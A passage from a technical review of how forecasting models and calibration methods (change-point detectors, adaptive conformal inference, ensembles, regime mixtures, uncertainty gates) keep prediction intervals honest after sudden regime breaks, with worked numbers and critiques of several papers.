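| S4 | 90.4%, 0.03 | 86.2%, 0.56 | 90.0%, 4,298 |
| Data since latest break | 86.3%, 0.20 | 85.8%, 23.9 | 90.1%, 4,042 |

Modelling regimes helped on unemployment and sleep, but on the chaotic system, S4 reached similar coverage with intervals a quarter as wide as the hidden-regime model's. Training only on data since the latest break worked very badly for unemployment, where the intervals were over 30 times as wide as the hidden-regime model's and still had lower coverage. With monthly data, a new segment contains few observations to learn from. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage after switches separately, and they note that the stored errors delay the response to a switch.

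### Detecting the break

A detector can tell the forecaster when to discard old errors, but it has to collect evidence first. The classic CUSUM test adds up how much better a new regime explains each observation than the old one does. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible worst-case average delay is approximately

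$$\frac{\log A}{I}$$

where $A$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ is the average evidence per observation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The table uses Gaussian data and one false alarm per 1,000 days.

| Change | Evidence per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation triples | 2.90 | 2.4 days |
| Mean rises by 2 standard deviations | 2.00 | 3.5 days |
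| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 55 days |
| Standard deviation rises by 20% | 0.038 | 180 days |

Allowing only one false alarm in 10,000 days lengthens every delay by a third. These delays are optimistic because they are calculated for a detector given the exact distributions before and after the break. If the alarm comes on day three, a forecaster who discards all errors from before the break must wait 16 more days for a finite 95% conformal interval.

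Heavy tails make false alarms more common. In the first row of the table, a single error of 4.2 standard deviations triggers the alarm. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, errors at least this large occur about once in 190 days even without a break. A detector that requires a run of large errors avoids these false alarms but reacts later.

Conformal test martingales, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, limit the influence of a single shock by using ranks. If the errors are exchangeable, $p=r/n$ is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, where the new error is the $r$-th largest of $n$. The test starts with capital of 1 and bets on small values of $p$, for example by multiplying the capital by $1/(2\sqrt p)$ each day. Under exchangeability, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

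Three errors in a row that each rank in the top 1% raise the capital to 125, but a single error that is the largest of 1,000 raises it only to 16, however extreme it is. In calm periods, typical capital shrinks by about 18% a day, so after a few months almost nothing is left to detect a break with. Restarting the bets solves this but allows occasional false alarms. Ordinary volatility clustering can also trigger an alarm even without a break.

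Bayesian online change-point detection, introduced by Ryan Adams and David MacKay in 2007, keeps a probability for every possible time since the last break and updates these probabilities after each outcome. The forecast is a mixture of the predictions for all these times, weighted by their probabilities. The interval therefore starts to widen while the break is still uncertain, without requiring a yes-or-no decision about whether it has happened.

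In the earlier example with a 2% daily chance that the standard deviation triples, an error of 3 raises the probability of a break to 27% and widens the next day's 90% interval from ±1.69 to about ±2.8. If a break has occurred, that interval covers about 65% of outcomes. An error of 4 raises the probability to 89%. But the calculation assumes Gaussian noise in both regimes. If the old regime had heavy tails, errors of this size would be much weaker evidence of a break.

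### When outcomes arrive late

A forecast made $h$ steps ahead can't be scored until $h$ steps later. When a break occurs, the forecaster has already issued intervals for the next $h$ outcomes. With hourly data and forecasts a day ahead, if the spread tripled, about 14 of the next 24 outcomes would fall outside their intervals before any correction could take effect.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse ACI in this setting. The update becomes

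$$\alpha_{t+h}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

With $h=5$, the outcome at step 1 affects the interval for step 6, which affects step 11, and so on. The method works like five separate copies of ACI, each updated on a fifth of the outcomes. The long-run guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to the delay $h$. With the earlier settings, the bound on the coverage error rises from $181/T$ to $181h/T$, and the limit on excess misses from 21 to $21h$.

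The experiment simulated abrupt changes and measured how long the coverage of 90% intervals, calculated over the most recent 100 steps, stayed below 89%. The table shows how long the first dip lasted when the method used the latest 250 errors.

| Change | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |
| Standard deviation × 1.5 | 1 | 158 | 216 | 243 |
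| Standard deviation × 3 | 114 | 138 | 158 | 158 |
| Standard deviation × 8 | 132 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

These durations overstate how long the intervals were too narrow, because a burst of misses stays in a 100-step average for 100 steps. Longer delays generally made the dips deeper but not always longer. One reason may be that El Halabi and Brandt generally used larger step sizes at the longest delays. They chose the best step size for each setting after seeing the results, which a forecaster could not do.

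Keeping only 100 errors shortened the dip in 24 of 28 comparisons after a change in the mean. After a change in spread, keeping 250 errors gave the shorter dip in 27 of 35. The step sizes selected for the 100-error version were smaller after the change in spread, so the second result doesn't show that a longer memory is better in itself.

Late information is useful only if conditions last long enough. In the GARCH model, a shock's effect on the variance fades over roughly $-1/\log(a+b)$ steps, which is about 20 when $a+b$ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Scaling by current volatility improved the interval score when the delay was well below this fade time, but worsened it when the delay was as long or longer. With a fade time of 100 steps and a delay of 300, scaling by the true future volatility would have improved the score by about 20%. A forecaster therefore has to predict volatility at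 the target date instead of carrying today's value forward.

### Which breaks leave time to react

Gradual changes are the easiest to follow because each day's interval needs only a small correction. If the standard deviation grows by 1% a day, a Gaussian 90% interval based on the last 20 errors covers about 86% of outcomes, and one based on the last 100 covers 72%. A sudden change in scale causes more misses at first, but volatility scaling can recover much of the lost coverage within days if the new volatility lasts and outcomes arrive promptly. Intervals can adjust even faster when an earlier regime returns and the forecaster can recognize it from the inputs, because errors from that regime are already available.

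An unprecedented break, such as Gazprom's first cut in gas deliveries, offers none of these advantages. Faster adaptation could have improved the intervals over the following months, but not the interval already issued for the first day.

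## Can a model be trained to state more uncertainty when it should?

The methods in the last section widen intervals after errors occur. Researchers have also tried to change the model itself so that it widens its intervals as soon as its inputs look risky. Networks can learn to do this for turbulence like that in their training data, but there is little evidence that they do it for a new kind of break.

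### Penalties on coverage and width

A network can learn the two ends of an interval directly. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) starts from the principle that intervals should be as narrow as possible while containing the stated share of outcomes. Its quality-driven loss for a batch of $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,(U_i-L_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\max\big(0,\;(1-\alpha)-\text{coverage}\big)^2$$

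where $k_i$ is 1 if interval $i$ contains its outcome and 0 if not, and $c$ is the number that do. The first term is the average width of the successful intervals. As Schlueter and colleagues explain, it leaves out the misses because an interval that has already missed shouldn't shrink further. The second term is zero when coverage reaches the target. Coverage over $n$ independent forecasts has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared shortfall in standard deviations. With 100 forecasts and a 90% target, one standard deviation is 3 points, and a shortfall of 10 points costs $11\lambda$.

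*Prediction Intervals* (2020) trains several networks on this loss and combines their intervals. The original loss does not train a point forecast, but later versions such as *PIVEN* (2020) add one.

The loss checks coverage only across the whole batch, which is a flaw when conditions change. In the earlier series, 95% of days are calm (standard deviation 1) and 5% are turbulent (standard deviation 5). If the network's inputs show which kind of day is coming, the correct 90% intervals are ±1.64 and ±8.22. But narrowing the turbulent intervals removes a lot of width while lowering average coverage only slightly. If the penalty is strong enough to hold average coverage at 90%, the loss is smallest with intervals of ±1.76 and ±3.33, which cover 92% of calm days and only 50% of turbulent ones. The interval score, which is proper, is worse for these intervals (5.8) than for the correct ones (5.0).

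In the gas-price study, this penalty raised a convolutional network's coverage during the shock but worsened its interval score. Other penalties target calibration at many levels or in one part of the distribution, as the tail penalty for wind forecasts described earlier does.

### Giving the spread a memory

Many networks that predict variance treat each future step separately, although turbulence tends to persist. Wang and colleagues add a small recurrent network that carries a volatility state from the past window into the forecast period. It works like a flexible version of GARCH in which the weight on past volatility can depend on the situation. The model is trained with a Gaussian likelihood loss that down-weights turbulent points, as described earlier.

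One comparison isolates the effect of the memory by changing only the part of the model that predicts the spread. On two benchmark datasets, with forecasts of 96 and 192 steps, nominal 95% intervals covered 90% to 91% of outcomes without the memory and 94% to 95% with it. The intervals with the memory were also about 17% narrower, so the better coverage didn't come from widening every interval. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t or a mixture didn't improve the results further. These results are averages over whole test periods, and Wang and colleagues don't report the days after a break separately.

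### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Ensembles instead estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between equally plausible models. Bayesian neural networks do the same, using a probability distribution over their weights rather than one fixed set. Monte Carlo dropout approximates such a network. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared these kinds of methods on image, text and advertising data that differed increasingly from the training data. Every method's calibration deteriorated as the shift grew, but ensembles usually deteriorated least, even with only five networks.

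When Lebedev and colleagues compared methods on German electricity prices, ensembles were also better calibrated than a single network, but Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated than both. The earlier table showed the 90% intervals, but the 98% intervals matter more for rare losses.

| Model | Coverage of 98% interval | Average width (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| One network with Gaussian likelihood | 91.5% | 83 |
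| Ensemble of ten | 94.6% | 94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | 96.0% | 89 |
| One network, width from recent errors | 96.8% | 101 |
| Linear model with GARCH | 97.6% | 81 |
| Linear model, width from recent errors | 98.2% | 84 |

The single network missed more than four times as often as stated, the ensemble nearly three times as often, and dropout twice as often. Doubling the ensemble from five networks to ten raised 90% coverage by only 0.2 points. But the ensemble's coverage varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the 90% interval, compared with 3.6 for a single network.

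A lack of turbulence in the training data can't explain the shortfall, because the networks trained on prices up to November 2022, which include the energy crisis. The test year was mostly calmer, apart from a spike above 800 euros in November 2024.

Disagreement among ensemble members also has to be very large to make up for an increase in noise. If each member forecasts a standard deviation of 1 and the true value has risen to 3, the members' point forecasts would need a standard deviation of 2.8 to supply the missing variance. Nothing about training them all on the same record would make their forecasts differ that much.

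### Mixing known regimes

Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), in *DeRegiME*, build the regimes into the forecast. A gate, which is a small network that outputs weights, assigns a probability $\pi_r$ to each of several learned regimes, and the predictive distribution is a mixture:

$$p(y)=\sum_r \pi_r\; t_{\nu_r}\!\big(y;\ \mu+\delta,\ \sigma_r\big)$$

Each regime has its own scale $\sigma_r$ and degrees of freedom $\nu_r$, while all share the mean forecast $\mu$. The correction $\delta$ comes from a Gaussian process, which treats two situations as similar if the gate assigns them to the same regime. The full formula averages over the uncertainty in $\delta$. The regime probabilities can differ between forecast steps, so a shock can be the main influence on tomorrow's forecast but have little effect on next week's.

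The learned regimes look sensible. On influenza data, outbreaks coincided with a regime that had heavier tails, and on the pound's exchange rate, the gate switched abruptly around the start of the eurozone debt crisis. Across ten datasets and three underlying networks, the log score (the average negative log-likelihood) improved by 20.3%, the CRPS by 3.0% and the squared error by 4.7% compared with a single Student-t output.

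The first of these percentages is hard to interpret because a log score can be close to zero or negative, and its zero point depends on the units of the data. Half of it comes from one dataset, where the score with one of the three networks went from −0.221 to −0.285, a 29% improvement. If the data were in units ten times smaller, both scores would be 2.3 higher and the same improvement would be 3%. The CRPS gain is a better guide to the size of the benefit.

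The stock-index data are the most relevant test because their test period, December 2017 to December 2024, includes the COVID-19 crash. On these data, the log score improved by 1.4%, with an uncertainty of 2.6 percentage points, and it got worse with one of the three networks. Wood and colleagues score the forecasts on squared error, CRPS and log score, none of which measures coverage separately.

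A mixture can also be no wider than its widest regime. Suppose a gate has learned a calm regime with standard deviation 1 and a turbulent one with standard deviation 3, both Gaussian, and then a new regime begins with standard deviation 10. Even if the gate puts all its weight on the turbulent regime, the 90% interval is ±4.93 and covers only 38% of outcomes. Student-t regimes would help at very high confidence levels but not much at 90%.

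### Updates driven by an error certificate

A model can also go on learning after deployment, at the risk of learning the wrong lesson from a few recent outcomes. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, freeze the trained forecaster and update only a small Bayesian correction to its output $z$:

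$$\hat y = z + s\,(z\,\Delta W+\Delta b),\qquad 0<s<1$$

When the gate $s$ is near zero, the forecast returns to the original. After each outcome, the method adjusts the correction to reduce the latest error plus a "certificate", which has three parts:

$$\hat R+\Gamma+\tfrac12\,\hat D$$

$\hat R$ is the error on stored training examples. $\Gamma$ grows as the correction moves away from its starting point. $\hat D$ measures whether random draws of the correction disagree more or less on recent inputs than on the training inputs. It doesn't require outcomes, so it can respond before the forecast is due.

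The researchers trained three forecasters on readings from one electricity transformer, then applied them to a transformer in a different region and measured their coverage.

| Forecaster | 95% interval, unadapted: coverage | Width | Adapted: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.5% | 1.69 | 93.4% | 2.16 |
| Autoformer, a transformer | 38.8% | 1.73 | 95.0% | 2.27 |
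| GPT4TS, based on a language model | 63.9% | 1.54 | 94.2% | 2.22 |

The intervals widened by only 28% to 44%, so most of the recovery came from better-centred forecasts. For the convolutional network, the average error 96 hours ahead fell from 2.56 to 0.56. Another method restored the same network's coverage to over 99%, but its intervals were 57 units wide.

These gains depend on unrealistically fast feedback. In the main tests, the full outcome of each forecast became available one step later, even when the forecast covered the next 96 hours. Huang and colleagues also tried longer delays. The table gives average absolute errors.

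| When outcomes arrive | Transformer readings, 96 hours | Influenza, 48 weeks | New York weather, 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.56 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| After one step | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| After half the forecast period | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| After the full forecast period | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.07 |

With the full delay, adapting the model gave worse influenza and weather forecasts than leaving it unchanged, although large weather errors became rarer. The first hours of an outcome arrive early, so a method that used them separately could improve on the results in the last row.

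The certificate is also a weaker guarantee than its name implies. The underlying theorem has a fourth term for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when a pandemic alters how influenza spreads. The method omits this term because nobody can estimate it before the outcomes arrive. When the researchers added it in hindsight, the bound exceeded 1, the highest value its error measure can take, in two of four tests. The disagreement term is meant to detect the shift, but in sensitivity tests on the second transformer, it contributed at most about 0.03 to a certificate of 1.44 at its default scale. Other scales raised it to as much as 0.41 but hardly changed the forecasts' average absolute error. The certificate still helped by restraining the updates, since removing it generally made the forecasts less accurate.

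### Uncertainty as a control signal

In most networks, the estimated uncertainty affects only the output. Uncertainty-Gated Generative Modeling (UGGM), published by Gu and Zhang in March 2026, also uses it to control how the network represents its inputs and combines them.

The control is a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}(W u_t+b)$$

where $u_t$ summarises the estimated noise and model uncertainty. The gate first scales the random noise in the network's internal representation, $z_t=\mu_t+g_t\,\sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t$. According to Gu and Zhang, a smaller gate means more conservative behaviour under higher uncertainty.

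Uncertainty also enters the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part $j$ of the input influences the processing of part $i$. Ordinary attention weights depend on a similarity $s_{ij}$. UGGM multiplies in a confidence factor:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}\,e^{-a(\sigma_i+\sigma_j)}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}\,e^{-a(\sigma_i+\sigma_k)}}$$

If $a=1$, raising an input's $\sigma_j$ by 1 reduces its weight relative to the others to 37% of what it was. But $\sigma_i$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Only differences in uncertainty between inputs matter, and a break that makes the whole window more uncertain by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. The paper's appendix gives another version, which multiplies the similarity by a confidence between 0 and 1. This reduces positive similarities but raises negative ones towards zero. For example, an unreliable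 input with a similarity of −2 and a confidence of 0.1 gets six times its former weight relative to an input whose score is unchanged.

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}+\lambda_1\big(1-\mathrm{Corr}(|y-\mu|,\sigma)\big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_t(g_t-g_{t-1})^2$$

The first is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The second, which Gu and Zhang call calibration alignment, rewards a spread that is large where errors are large. The third keeps the gate from changing quickly.

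### What the calibration term leaves free

A correlation doesn't change when one of its variables is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. Dividing every stated spread by ten therefore leaves the calibration term unchanged, although 90% intervals would then cover only about 13% of Gaussian outcomes. In the example with calm and turbulent days, a spread that rises by 1% on turbulent days gets the same correlation as one that rises fivefold.

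The likelihood fixes the scale of the stated spread, because dividing a correct spread by ten raises the average negative log-likelihood by 47. The complete loss therefore rules out such a forecast on the training data, but the calibration term does nothing to prevent it. That term helps only by training the model to rank situations by risk. The term can't reach zero even when the ranking is right, because individual errors are random. A forecaster with exactly the right spreads for the calm and turbulent days would have a correlation of 0.61.

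The smoothness term penalizes a fast response. Lowering the gate from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step adds a penalty of 0.36, while doing it in six equal steps adds only 0.06. The term therefore suits gradual changes better than sudden breaks.

### A gate that narrows the forecast

The more serious problem lies in how the model draws its forecasts. Each sample is

$$\hat y=\mu_y+g'\,\sigma_y\,\varepsilon$$

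and by default $g'$ is the same gate as before. If the gate shrinks as uncertainty rises, the sampled forecasts become narrower when they should become wider. With a correct $\sigma_y$, a gate of 0.5 reduces the coverage of a 90% interval to 59%, and a gate of 0.2 reduces it to 26%.

The confusion may come from the word "conservative". Gu and Zhang use it for forecasts that stay close to the mean, whereas a risk manager would normally use it for forecasts with a wider range.

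Several things could offset the narrowing. The loss doesn't require the gate to fall as uncertainty rises, so the gate might rise with it after training. The network could also learn an inflated $\sigma_y$, and users may predict $g'$ separately. Gu and Zhang also allow the user to multiply the spread by a constant $\kappa$ above 1 when it passes a threshold, but with a gate of 0.5 this widens the forecast only if $\kappa$ is above 2. The paper doesn't show how the gate behaved in practice.

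*Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a more transparent gate, which combines a point forecast with a sampled one and sets their weights for each variable and forecast step. A weighted average of the two is never wider than the sampled forecast, so here too the sampled forecast has to be wide enough for the worst conditions.

### The evidence from New York

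Gu and Zhang built their method on an existing generator of possible futures. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Real-Time Electricity Market Signals via Interpretable Generative AI*, Wang, Zhao and Tong (2024) prove that the generator's samples follow the true distribution under ideal training, and they tested it on both probabilistic and point measures. But in *Generative Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting and Applications in Grid Operations*, Wang and Tong (2024) present the theory for stationary series, whose statistical properties don't change over time, and a regime shift violates that assumption.

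The test used New York electricity data, which the paper describes as load in one place and as prices in others. The model forecast the next 24 hours from the previous week, starting in January 2023. Squared error fell from 0.3508 for the original generator to 0.1281 with UGGM, a cut of 63.5%. The comparison changes the gate, the attention and the loss together, so it can't show which of them helped.

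The size of the cut is also uncertain because the results table is inconsistent. The squared error is about 45 times the normalised squared error for each of the 14 other forecasters, but 16 times for the original generator and 11 times for UGGM, which suggests that the errors are not all in the same units. On the normalised measure, UGGM's improvement is 46%, and a simple recurrent network has a lower error than UGGM (0.0092 against 0.0119).

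None of these errors measures overconfidence. Gu and Zhang drew 500 samples for each forecast, enough to compute interval coverage, but they used only the samples' mean and median.

The abstract also claims greater robustness "under shock intervals", citing a fall from 0.2739 to 0.1748. The table lists these numbers as median-based errors, and the paper defines no shock period. A median squared error would leave out the worst half of the errors, where a shock would appear. The numbers may instead be the average squared error of the median forecast. A median squared error should equal the square of the median absolute error, and it does to within 2% for the 14 other forecasters, but not for the original generator or UGGM. The column therefore seems to mix two measures, neither of which specifically measures error during shocks.

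### Caution outside the training data

Even a well-designed penalty can train a model to state more uncertainty only under conditions that appear in the training data. Two networks could give identical forecasts for every training day, yet one could give intervals three times as wide as the other on inputs unlike any of those days. The coverage penalty, the likelihood and the correlation term would be the same for both, so training would not favor the one with wider intervals. The width of the intervals on such inputs depends on the network's architecture and on any bias toward simple solutions. Gaussian processes give wider intervals far from the training data, but in the engineering tests these were sometimes too wide to be useful.

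The same problem occurs in a weaker form when conditions are rare in the training data. If one day in a batch of 100 is turbulent and the network always misses it, while covering 90% of the others, total coverage is 89.1% and the quality-driven penalty is only $0.09\lambda$. Giving such days more weight would increase the penalty, but the network would still be learning from a handful of cases.

### Training on simulated breaks

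A modeller can simulate the missing conditions by taking an ordinary series, choosing a random date, and from then on changing the series' level, multiplying its deviations or making its spikes last longer. The modeller then trains the network on many such series, using a proper score. Ideally, the network learns to forecast like a Bayesian who treats the simulator as the true source of the data, so its prediction interval starts to widen after the first surprising value and widens further as evidence of a new regime builds up.

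The simulations also need to include one-off shocks and sensor faults that are not followed by a regime change. Without them, the network would learn to treat every large move as the start of a new regime and would overreact, as the pretrained forecasters did to damaged inputs.

The frequency of simulated breaks determines how wide the network's intervals are before a break. Suppose the true risk that the standard deviation triples tomorrow is 2%, but the simulator uses 20% to provide enough examples. The network's 90% interval is then ±2.37, as in the earlier record with 20% turbulent days, instead of ±1.69. This adds 14 percentage points of coverage on the day of the break but makes the intervals 40% too wide on all other days. Recalibrating on a calm record would remove both the extra width and the added coverage.

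Simulated breaks must also resemble real ones. A modeller who considered a threefold rise in volatility severe would have greatly underestimated the change in Dutch gas, where volatility rose about 25-fold. The real break may instead be a change in dynamics that the modeller never thought to simulate.

Few studies have tested the idea. Wang and colleagues tried their volatility model on a sine wave whose noise switched abruptly between standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The predicted spread had a correlation of 0.985 with the true spread. This shows that a network can learn a recurring switch, but not that the predicted spread was the right size. The copied price peak helped the LSTM in the gas study, but using it required hindsight. Osthus and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training transformers partly on simulated epidemics that were not copies of COVID-19, but the transformers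 were still overconfident beyond the first week.
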